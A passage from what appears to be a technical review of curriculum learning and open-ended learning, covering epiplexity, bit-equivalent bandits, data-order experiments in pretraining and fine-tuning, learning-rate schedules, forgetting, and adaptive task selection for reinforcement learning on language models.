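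This method is a heuristic and can overstate structure. A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a "student" network on text sampled from a "teacher" network. It counts the bits needed to convey each sample to someone who already has the student. These bits measure the disagreement between the two networks, so the student's description does not include the randomness of the original data. Requential coding typically takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets similarly. *Requential Coding* reports a sensible ranking, with random and repeating strings at the bottom, images well above them and text at the top.

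Both methods need a training run, which makes them awkward for choosing the next task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) replaces the final loss with the current loss, so that a system can select data while it trains.

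#### What more computation changes

Finzi and colleagues argue that epiplexity usually rises with computation, because larger models trained for longer find more structure. For a fixed data set, however, it approaches a ceiling. If the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks as (D/D₀)^−β, where D is the number of training tokens and D₀ and β are constants, the ceiling for a data set of N tokens is

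(β/(1 − β)) · D₀^β · N^(1−β).

With β = 0.3, for example, doubling the data raises the ceiling by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. More computation can postpone exhaustion of a fixed data set, but it can't raise the ceiling, which requires new data.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to systems that write their own training data, and also estimate learnable information in self-play runs. They argue that a model of fixed size can absorb only a limited amount of structure from its own output, however the tasks change, so its capacity must grow for it to keep improving. In support, they note that a larger budget can never increase the total description length, since every program available before is still available. This is true, but the total is the sum of structure and apparent randomness,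 so it does not prove that the structure increases.

Structure can even decrease, as Finzi and colleagues found when they trained networks with different amounts of computation on rule 54. At smaller budgets, the best networks predicted the final row directly, and epiplexity rose with computation, probably because they were learning more of the recurring shapes and how these collide. Beyond a certain budget, the best network worked through the intermediate rows, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, likely because this network had learned the rule itself, which takes few bits to state but many steps to apply. A fall in epiplexity may therefore mean that a learner has found a simpler explanation.

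Epiplexity also measures how much structure a learner absorbs, whether or not that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, those networks were better than the others at judging who stood to win from a position, but about equally good at chess puzzles.

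### How much information a better reward requires

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything, because an agent could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without ever earning more reward. They instead propose the bit-equivalent, which counts only information that the agent needs for a higher reward.

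They study bandits, named after slot machines. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the choice has no effect on later steps. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the chosen action. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average.

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice depends on the facts. It is zero when the choice is made without any information about them. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent over the steps so far grows in proportion to time.

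#### Two environments that run out

If an agent has 1,024 actions, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each choice can therefore use at most 10 bits of information about the environment, regardless of how large the rewards are or how long the agent practises. The agent may learn far more than 10 bits, since a reward with endless decimal places can contain infinitely many, but nearly all of them are useless for deciding which action to take.

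Even an environment with infinitely many actions limits what an agent can learn if the actions are unrelated. Suppose the average reward of each action is an independent draw from the same distribution. After T steps the agent has tried at most T actions, and it has no way to tell the untried ones apart. Its knowledge can therefore single out at most one of about T actions, which takes log₂ T bits. That is 10 bits after 1,024 steps, 20 after about a million and 30 after about a billion. Each further bit requires doubling the total number of steps, so the bit-equivalent of the agent's knowledge grows only logarithmically. The environment never quite runs out of useful information, but the agent acquires it ever more slowly.

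#### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy then constructed an environment to which neither limit applies. It has infinitely many components, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. An action can switch on any finite set of components, and the reward is the sum of their values plus noise.

Switching on an unknown component lowers the reward by 1 on average, so an agent without information should leave everything off and get a reward of 0. If it knows a component's value exactly, it can switch the component on only when the value is positive. The chance of a positive value is about 15.9%, and positive values average about 0.525. Knowing one component's value therefore raises the expected reward by 0.159 × 0.525, or about 0.083.

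That gain is small, but there is always another component to learn. An agent that knows twelve components earns about 1 unit of reward per step, and one that knows 1,200 earns about 100. The information required grows in proportion to the reward. Zhu and Van Roy's bounds imply that an expected reward of 100 requires at least about 290 bits, and that about 760 are enough. If the environment had only the first ten components, the agent would again have 1,024 possible actions and could learn at most 10 bits, and its best expected reward would be about 0.83.

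An agent does not benefit from an endless supply of new components if it tries to consider them all at once. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws one plausible value for every unknown quantity and acts as if these values were true. Among 1,000 untested components, about 159 would receive a positive draw. The agent would switch these on, and its total loss would average about 159, because the draws are unrelated to the real values. With infinitely many components, the method does not produce a valid action. But an agent that considers only a fixed number of components soon reaches that limit.

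Zhu and Van Roy proved that an intermediate design succeeds. The agent uses Thompson sampling on a limited set of components that grows over time. In their proof, training runs in phases that double in length, and the number of components grows in proportion. This is a form of staged learning in which the target expands at a pace the agent can keep up with. They add that other methods might also work, and that theirs may be fragile because the schedule must be set in advance.

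The insatiable bandit has endless components to learn, but they are independent and equally hard, so learning one doesn't help with the next and their order doesn't matter. The theory also covers only one-step choices. In most environments of interest, such as a game or a long proof, an action changes what the agent can do later. Zhu and Van Roy leave the extension to such environments for future work.

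Their definition also differs from the everyday idea of having more to learn. In a variant of the insatiable bandit, they limit the expected reward to the range from 0 to 1 and prove that the environment is still open-ended. An agent that has reached 0.999 can gain at most another 0.001, though ever smaller gains still require more information. A person paying for the computation would have good reason to stop there, even though the environment always has more to teach as measured by the bit-equivalent.

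### Predicting progress from past progress

A practical system usually has only its own record to judge by. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask what it can infer from that record about future progress. They consider the shortest program that can produce some data within a given running time. As the time limit rises, shorter programs become usable, and each drop in length is an advance in compression. The stagnation length is the gap between the time limit at the last advance and the present limit.

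The central result is that the probability of any further advance and the expected gain from it both fall exponentially with the stagnation length s. Each is about 2^−s, apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Ten more units of stagnation therefore reduce the expected gain by a factor of about 1,000. The size and number of earlier advances matter little, provided they are not tiny. This suggests giving priority to the task that improved most recently, whereas some methods choose tasks by the size of the latest improvement.

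The exact prediction depends on what kind of data the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions:

- Under the length prior, the data themselves are random bits, and shorter strings are more likely.
- Under the algorithmic prior, random bits form a program whose output is the data, so strings with short programs are more likely.
- Under the speed prior, slow programs are less likely as well.

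The exponential decline holds for the first two priors, but the algorithmic prior gives much higher estimates of further progress. If 100 bits of possible compression remain, it makes a further advance about 99 times as likely and the expected gain about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, the expected gain is practically zero, because a fast program that compressed the data further would probably have turned up already.

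These theorems measure stagnation in bits of program complexity, not in hours or training steps. Converting bits to running time uses the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three simple systems, each from a family that can in principle carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a certain length, for at most 100,000 steps each:

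| System | How it works | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Repeatedly delete two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | A cellular automaton, here with 512 cells | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with very few instructions, seven of which they used | about 2.3 billion |

Many outputs came from several programs that ran at different speeds. For each, the researchers traced how the shortest program able to finish within the time limit changed as the limit rose. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the steps since the last advance increased. The main departure from the theory was that the speed prior was less pessimistic, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

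The tests show that the pattern does not depend on impossible running times, but short programs run exhaustively differ greatly from a neural network in training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that natural phenomena such as weather and living things behave differently, since each discovery about them tends to uncover more puzzles. In that case, a long history of steady progress would be a better guide to whether there is more to learn than the time since the last advance.

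The prediction is also only an average. A rule that ends training on a task after a fixed period without progress could have stopped Huang and colleagues' models during the long plateau before their sudden jump.

### Exhausted or stuck?

The measures differ in what they require and in what they can reveal:

| Measure | Can anyone compute it? | Does it look forward? | Can it tell exhausted from stuck? |
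|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes, after deciding which situations count as the same | No | No |
| Prediction error | Yes | Only if errors can be reduced | No |
| Learning progress | Yes, by training and then testing | No | No, it is zero in both cases |
| Compression progress | Approximately, after training | No | No, it is zero in both cases |
| Novelty with learnability | Only over a limited period | In the definition, but not in a finite record | Partly |
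| Epiplexity | Estimates only, from training runs | Only by extrapolating | Only by comparing learners |
| Bit-equivalent | In simple models with known probabilities | Yes | Yes, in those models |
| Stagnation length | Yes, from the record of progress | Yes, on average | No |

The bit-equivalent does best in the last column because it depends only on the environment, not the agent. In the ten-component insatiable bandit, the best expected reward is 0.83, so an agent that levels off at 0.3 must be stuck. But this calculation requires the probabilities behind every reward, which nobody has for a body of text or a collection of programming problems. Practical systems use rougher signals, such as the number of newly solved environments in a simulated world.

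If a learner's success rate p is 1 on every task, and success is all that counts, the environment has nothing left to teach it. If p is 0 on the remaining tasks, they may be impossible, beyond the learner's capacity, or just too hard for it at its current stage.

Parity shows how misleading a single learning curve can be. In Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment, the network that trained only on uniform inputs did no better than it would have with random labels. Its learning progress and compression progress were practically zero, and an epiplexity estimate from its loss curve would have been too. Yet the network trained in stages learned the hidden function, which takes only about 69 bits to specify, enough to identify which 20 of the 100 inputs matter.

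If the learner includes its training method, the uniform inputs were exhausted for the first network, for all practical purposes. If the learner is only a network of a certain size, they were not, because suitable weights existed and training failed to find them. Finzi and colleagues' formal definition takes the second view, since it considers every program that runs within the time limit, including those that no training method would find. They mention that one could restrict the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach. Their practical estimates are already close to this because they come from trained networks.

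The best available test is to change the learner and keep the tasks the same. If a network of the same size improves when it trains with different settings or in a different order, the original network was stuck. If only larger networks improve, the environment was probably exhausted for the smaller one. If none of them improves, what the networks have not learned may be noise, or it may contain a pattern that no one has found a way to learn. No efficient test can always distinguish these two possibilities, because the output of a secure pseudorandom generator passes every efficient test for randomness.

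## Experiments that change only the order of the training data

If several networks train on the same examples for the same number of steps and only the order differs, any difference between the finished networks must come from the order or from chance. Researchers have run this experiment thousands of times, first on images and more recently on language models. Most of the effects were small, and some disappeared when researchers added a better control or repeated the run.

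Order can matter because training steps do not commute: a step on batch 1 followed by a step on batch 2 leads to slightly different weights than the reverse. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and let the matrices H₁ and H₂ describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. For a small step size η, the two orders end up apart by about

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

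Each step is proportional to the step size η, so when η is small, the order of two steps matters far less than the steps themselves. In shuffled data, the small differences caused by order point in many directions and mostly cancel, but a systematic order may let them add up.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the training algorithm also has its own memory. Most algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, in which each gradient's weight is multiplied by a factor β at every step. A gradient's influence halves after ln 0.5/ln β steps, or about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and about 690 for β = 0.999. Gradients from the previous stage therefore still affect the first steps of a new one.

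The order of training data can have a large effect on a toy problem. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a network on arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, using 0.3% of all possible inputs. When the examples came in a new random order on every pass, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. It reached 99.5% within 660 passes under two orders that stayed fixed across passes. LeDoux had designed one of them to bring out a useful feature, but the other was random. A third fixed order prevented learning. These effects don't depend on going from easy to hard examples. Modular arithmetic has an exact periodic structure that ordinary text lacks, so effects this large are unlikely to carry over to text.

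### Photographs

Wu and colleagues ran the largest study of ordering on images, training more than 25,000 networks on four sets of photographs. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, they combined 180 pacing functions, which set how fast the training set grows, with three orders: easy first, hard first and, as the control, random.

Many of the resulting 540 curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 540 attempts would beat an average even if curricula had no effect. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three and took the best group. No curriculum beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin, and the three orders did about equally well.

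Part of the reason may be that networks already learn images in a fairly consistent order. Wu and colleagues trained networks on shuffled data, using 142 combinations of architecture and training method, and recorded when each network learned each image. Similar networks learned the same images early. Presenting easy images first hardly changed this order, but presenting hard images first did.

Easy-first training helped in short training runs. It had no advantage at 17,600 steps, but it beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps and by more at 352. At 352 steps, even the randomly ordered growing set beat ordinary training, so some of the gain probably came from repeating a small set of images rather than from choosing easy ones.

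Easy-first training also helped when labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, and easy-first training won by a wide margin at every level of noise. At 20% and 60%, however, the best schedules never introduced the mislabelled images, so the gain there came from leaving out bad data, which a filter could do without a curriculum.

### Fine-tuning on mathematics and logic

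In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, three pretrained language models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems with worked answers. They sorted the problems by several measures of difficulty, both from easiest to hardest and from hardest to easiest, and compared each order with a random shuffle. Some measures were based on the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps, and others on the model, such as its confidence in its answer.

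The table gives accuracy after sorting by the number of reasoning steps. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K: shuffled | Easy first | Hard first | MATH: shuffled | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

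Jia and colleagues concluded that no curriculum is best everywhere, and that the better direction depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. Their scores contradict their claim that sorting by problem difficulty consistently beat shuffling. On MATH, Mistral did worse than the shuffled baseline under all eight orders based on problem difficulty.

Each test used 512 problems, so at 60% accuracy a score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 3. Most of the gaps in the table could therefore be due to chance. Llama's gain of 8.4 points on GSM8K is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of well over a hundred comparisons. All three models did best on GSM8K when they trained on hard problems first, which is more convincing than Llama's gain alone.

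The order may have mattered because it determined what the model practised last, not because easy problems prepared it for hard ones. Hard-first training ends with short problems, which resemble GSM8K, while easy-first training ends with long ones, which are closer to MATH. Gemma and Llama scored highest on MATH after easy-first training, which is consistent with this explanation.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether the order of training problems helps prepare models for harder ones. They generated arithmetic word problems and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Difficulty was the number of steps, quantities or characters, so it didn't have to be estimated. Six models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights trained on the easier levels and were then tested on harder ones they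 had never seen. The researchers compared random order with easy-first, hard-first and mixed schedules, using both worked solutions and reinforcement learning, and gave every schedule the same number of updates.

No schedule had a consistent advantage over random order. These are the accuracies on chains of eleven or more arithmetic steps after reinforcement learning on chains of one to five:

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy first |
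|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training on short chains clearly helped the models solve long ones, but it helped equally in any order. This fits the theorems in which a mixture with enough easy examples works as well as a curriculum. Before any training, the smaller Llama model solved 95% of the one-step problems and 39% of the five-step ones. Random order therefore gave it plenty of easy problems to build on, and hardly any training problem was out of reach.

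Mordig and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of a fixed budget, so a schedule that reached the same accuracy sooner would have shown no advantage.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They used the same passages in four orders: random, sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, sorted by word frequency, and sorted by the variety of verbs. They also trained a model with 1 billion weights, but only in random order and in order of verb variety.

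Sorting had mixed effects on what the models learned and did not improve their ability overall. Ordering by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of "wh" question by about 9 points on average, mostly in the smallest models and not at all at 410 million weights. Ordering by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

Data order had a clearer effect on stability. In models with up to 160 million weights, random order eventually led to a fault in the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. In small models this layer is too narrow to represent all the patterns in the text, and late in training a few directions came to dominate it. The loss began to rise at about the same time. The sorted orders largely avoided this. At 410 million weights the orders differed little, and the run with 1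 billion weights showed no sign of a lasting advantage for sorted data.

A shorter experiment would not have revealed the problem, because the orders looked much alike between 10 and 60 billion tokens. Elgaar and Amiri also trained a small model with the verb-variety order reversed. Most of the accuracy advantage disappeared, but the output layer stayed healthier than under random order, so the easy-to-hard order cannot be the whole explanation. Sorting also changed the mix of sources over time. For example, ordering by word frequency put more computer code at the beginning, so its effects may have come from the code rather than from word frequency.

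Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). They trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty that included reading ease and variety of vocabulary. The most reliable method was to use a curriculum as a warm-up, which gave an improvement of about 3.1% at 100 billion tokens. The benefits extended to models with 1 and 3 billion weights. A practical advantage of a warm-up is that training need not end on an unusual slice of the data, as a fully sorted run always does.

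### Saving the best data for last

Developers of large models rarely sort their data by difficulty, but they often stage it by quality. Good text is scarce, so they train first on a broad collection of web pages and then on a smaller, better selection, in a phase called mid-training or annealing. Elgaar and Amiri describe two openly documented examples. OLMo 2 had a long first stage and a short second one with more high-quality sources, and Olmo 3 added a third stage for long documents. In *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, the share of high-quality data rose to 30% for the final tenth of training.

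The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that first trained on 10 trillion tokens, until its average score on more than 50 tests stopped improving. It then trained again on the best 1 trillion of those tokens, and the average rose. No second model continued on the full mixture for comparison, so other changes in training may have contributed to the rise. But if the change of mixture caused the gain, the model could still learn from the original data when its scores levelled off, and had only stopped benefiting from that particular mixture.

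#### The falling learning rate

Saving the best data for last conflicts with another standard practice, which is to lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle. The model then trains on its best data when its weights can change least. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for only 1% of the total step size, compared with 10% at a constant rate.

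Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, sorting the data from worst to best was much better than shuffling it. With the usual decay, the advantage shrank. They restored it by lowering the rate less and by averaging the weights of the last few saved versions of the model, which also reduces fluctuations in the weights. Together these changes raised the average test score by 1.64% over shuffling. This may explain why earlier attempts to sort pretraining data found little benefit.

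*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses more than 250 runs to measure how data schedules and learning rate schedules interact. In the main setting, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share α was mathematics. If mathematics makes up a share γ of the mixture once it enters, it has to enter after a fraction 1 − α/γ of this second phase. With α = 10%, pure mathematics starts 90% of the way through the phase and a half-and-half mixture starts at 80%, so the model sees the same number of mathematics tokens in both cases.

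When the learning rate fell throughout the phase, mixing in mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than training on pure mathematics at the end, but pure mathematics at the end was better when the rate stayed constant. This reversal appeared in every setting, so an experiment with only one learning-rate schedule cannot establish which order of data is better. The best results came from keeping the rate high when mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period with mathematics.

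The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another small language model. Using more curated data in the final 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but made the score slightly worse when the rate had been falling gradually all along.

The best place for valuable data may also be a little before the end. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), models whose learning rate fell to zero had the lowest loss after training on batches from slightly before the final stretch. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested whether such low-loss segments are the best place for high-quality data by retraining a model repeatedly, with the same data in a different tenth of the run each time. The data helped most in the segment where an ordinary finished model had the lowest loss. When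 the learning rate dropped in one large step, that segment came just before the drop.

#### A test with the mixture held constant

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for ordering at a larger scale. After a shared first phase, the researchers trained a model with 2 billion weights on the same 960 billion tokens, either in random order or from lower to higher quality. They ranked passages only against others from the same source and drew the same proportion from every source at each point in training, so the sorted run kept roughly the same mix of web text, code and mathematics throughout. This removes the main confounder in the Pile experiment.

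When the learning rate fell during both runs, the model trained on sorted data averaged 57.17 over 15 tests, and the one trained on data in random order averaged 55.99. To produce the final model, Luo and colleagues went back to a late point in the sorted run, continued at a constant learning rate and averaged six saved versions. This model scored 57.81. Starting the same procedure from a slightly earlier point gave 56.80, which is lower than the plain sorted run. The final model's 0.64-point gain over that run may therefore come partly from picking the best of several attempts.

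The 1.18-point gain from sorting is also somewhat uncertain, because the higher-quality data may have contained test questions. Luo and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since the final model kept its lead over the random-order model after both were fine-tuned in the same way.

### What stages cost

#### Forgetting

A network that moves on to new material can lose what it learned before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 7, and then on sums involving two. The network quickly lost the ability to answer the first set while learning the second. They called this catastrophic interference, now usually known as catastrophic forgetting.

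Modern language models forget less severely. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 models with up to 14 billion weights. In one experiment, they taught a model two mathematical skills, such as algebra and geometry, either one after the other or mixed together. The mixed model's accuracy was 4.3 points higher on the skill that the staged model had learned first, and 1.3 points higher on the other. About three quarters of the accuracy lost by staging was therefore due to forgetting, which a test of only the latest skill would have missed.

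Forgetting is more selective when two stages contradict each other. Chen and colleagues randomly split a set of problems in half and wrote the answers in numerals in one half and in words in the other. Training on the halves in sequence made almost no difference to how many problems the model could solve, but it strongly shifted the model's answers towards the style of the later stage. This shift disappeared when each training question specified the answer style. A final stage can therefore change a model's habits without affecting its ability, and strict marking may count this as a loss of skill.

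In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) saw something similar when they trained a language model to write programs for image-recognition networks. The reference programs were nearly identical in the first stage and became more varied later. At its best, the model produced working programs in 60% of attempts in the first stage, but only 7% when it reached the most varied stage. The original model, without fine-tuning, produced working programs in 47% of attempts when given the same prompts.

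Many of the failed programs lacked standard parts that the first stage emphasised. When an automatic repair added these parts, both models reached 53%. The best programs from the two models were about equally accurate, at roughly 96%, so staging affected reliability far more than peak performance. But each percentage comes from only 15 attempts, and the original model had no fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of the stages.

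The same drawback appears in large training runs. Solar Open 2's average test score fell slightly during its last training stage, which used long documents. The developers attributed this to the change in data and compensated by merging four saved versions of the model. In the experiments that combined web text and mathematics, the loss on web text rose as the final stage became more purely mathematical, whether the learning rate fell or stayed constant. The obvious remedy is to mix some earlier material into later stages, and Ding and Ye's mathematics results also improved when half of the data in each stage came from all levels.

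#### Loss of plasticity

Early training can also make a network worse at learning later, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which harms skills the network already has. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams trained image classifiers on half of a data set until they fitted it well, and then on all of it. These networks fitted the full set as well as networks trained on all of it from the start, but they were less accurate on unseen images. A curriculum whose first stage runs too long could have the same effect.

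The harm can also build up over many stages. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, so the network had become worse at learning. A self-improving system could therefore stop progressing in an environment where a fresh network would still learn a great deal.

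The learning rate may affect how well a language model can learn later. In *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, with and without lowering the rate. The models trained at a constant rate did consistently better after fine-tuning. They also found that lowering the rate leads to "sharper" solutions, where small changes to the weights hurt performance more, and suggested that this makes models less adaptable. A developer who chooses a model by its scores at the end of one stage may therefore choose one that is less prepared for the next.

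The final version of Puro-2B also stayed ahead of the model it was compared with after fine-tuning, but the two differed in learning rate and averaging as well as data order. The result shows that a model trained in stages can still learn well during fine-tuning, but not which of these choices helped.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree about which examples are easy. Elgaar and Amiri ordered text by word frequency and started with passages, many of them code, that were full of rare words, whereas Bengio and colleagues had started with the most common words. In one comparison by Jia and colleagues, the "reverse" order began with the problems the model was most confident about, which many people would call easy. Two studies of "easy-first" training can therefore report opposite results from similar orders, or the same result from opposite orders.

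The effect of data order also depends on the length of training, but not consistently. Wu and colleagues saw an advantage only in short runs, while the small models trained on the Pile showed one only in long runs. Chen and colleagues compared two orders throughout a single fine-tuning run and found that the better order changed three times. A study that tests its models only at the end would report whichever order happened to be ahead at that point.

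Some comparisons change more than the order. Chen and colleagues first used 962 algebra examples and 622 calculus examples, so swapping the order also changed the length of the final stage. When they cut both sets to 622 examples, the result reversed.

One data order can appear better than another by chance. The starting weights and the random order of the data both vary from run to run, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that they cause about the same amount of variation in the final loss. Suppose six orders are equally good, and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). On average, the best will still score 5 points above the worst. With 100 orders, the gap grows to 10 points, so trying more orders can make a worthless curriculum look better.

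In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the largest effect of order was 6.2 points on the combined score for two skills, which seemed statistically sound. When they repeated the whole procedure twice, the difference was 1.0 point in the same direction and then 1.5 points in the other. The effect of order changed direction between independent runs for two of the six pairs of skills. By contrast, doubling the amount of data reliably raised accuracy by about 4.6 points.

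## Experiments that choose tasks by the learner's current success rate

A schedule fixed in advance keeps presenting easy problems even if the model masters them sooner than expected, and in reinforcement learning those extra attempts are wasted. Adaptive selection instead estimates the model's success rate p during training and uses it to choose the next tasks from a pool. Most of the evidence comes from language models practising mathematics problems and puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

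### Discarding tasks that give no signal

The simplest rule discards every task on which all attempts succeed or all fail. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 17,000 competition problems. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. As it improved, it solved more of the problems on all 16 attempts, so fewer problems contributed to each update and the updates became noisier.

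Dynamic sampling draws a batch of problems, collects a group of attempts at each one, and discards every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. It keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups, then updates the weights. If half of all groups are discarded, filling a batch of 512 takes about 1,024 groups, or 16,384 attempts instead of 8,192.

Yu and colleagues tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and four changes to the algorithm raised this to 42%. Adding dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain of the five. This eight-point gain is equivalent to solving between two and three more problems. The score averages 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

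Uniform groups have zero advantage, so removing them doesn't change the direction of the update. On average, dynamic sampling pushes the weights in the same direction as plain GRPO, but each update is less noisy because it includes more groups with nonzero advantage. The exception is a version of GRPO that also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, since uniform groups still contribute the penalty. DAPO has no such penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training with the penalty on 190 problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantage vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

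*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for concentrating training on problems of middling difficulty. If a model has a 1% success rate on a problem and makes 16 attempts at it, 85% of groups contain no success. Dynamic sampling does discard these groups, but plain GRPO learns nothing from them either. The cause is the fixed number of attempts, and the remedy is to make more attempts at hard problems. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which trained a much larger model with reinforcement learning, reports that doing this cut the rate of uniform groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail, by 17%.

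A rule based on past results takes less compute because it requires no extra attempts. The training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) records each problem's success rate and drops the problem once that rate reaches 0.9. This raised the reward at which training was projected to level off. However, the rule never brings a problem back, even if the model later loses the ability to solve it.

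### Sampling by learnability score

Dynamic sampling treats all mixed groups alike, whether one attempt in eight succeeded or four. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, ranked the problems by their learnability score p(1 − p) instead. Before each update, their method does the following:

1. It draws four times as many problems as the batch needs.
2. The model makes eight attempts at each, which gives an estimate of p.
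3. The quarter of the problems with the highest scores become the training batch.

A problem with four successes in eight scores 0.25, and one with a single success scores 0.11, so the second usually loses its place.

Foster and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, one small update improves the success rate p by at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. This is only an upper limit, and they mention the coin toss as an exception.

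The experiments tested the method with three reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO and VinePPO trained a 1-billion-parameter model on either MATH or GSM8K. GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ORZ57K, a mixed collection of 57,000 problems, and that model's accuracy is an average over five other tests. The baseline in each case drew problems at random.

| Algorithm and training data | Accuracy with random selection | Accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to match the baseline's best |
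|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Accuracy rose in every case, but only by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The reduction in steps was larger. On MATH, the method produced an easy-to-hard order without anyone sorting the problems. It first chose problems with short worked solutions and later moved to ones with longer solutions, although it never used the solutions to choose.

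### A bandit that chooses between categories

LILO needs fresh attempts at every candidate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, avoided this cost by tracking whole categories, such as difficulty levels, instead of single problems. Each category is one arm of a bandit and has a running score Q, which starts at zero. The method repeats four steps:

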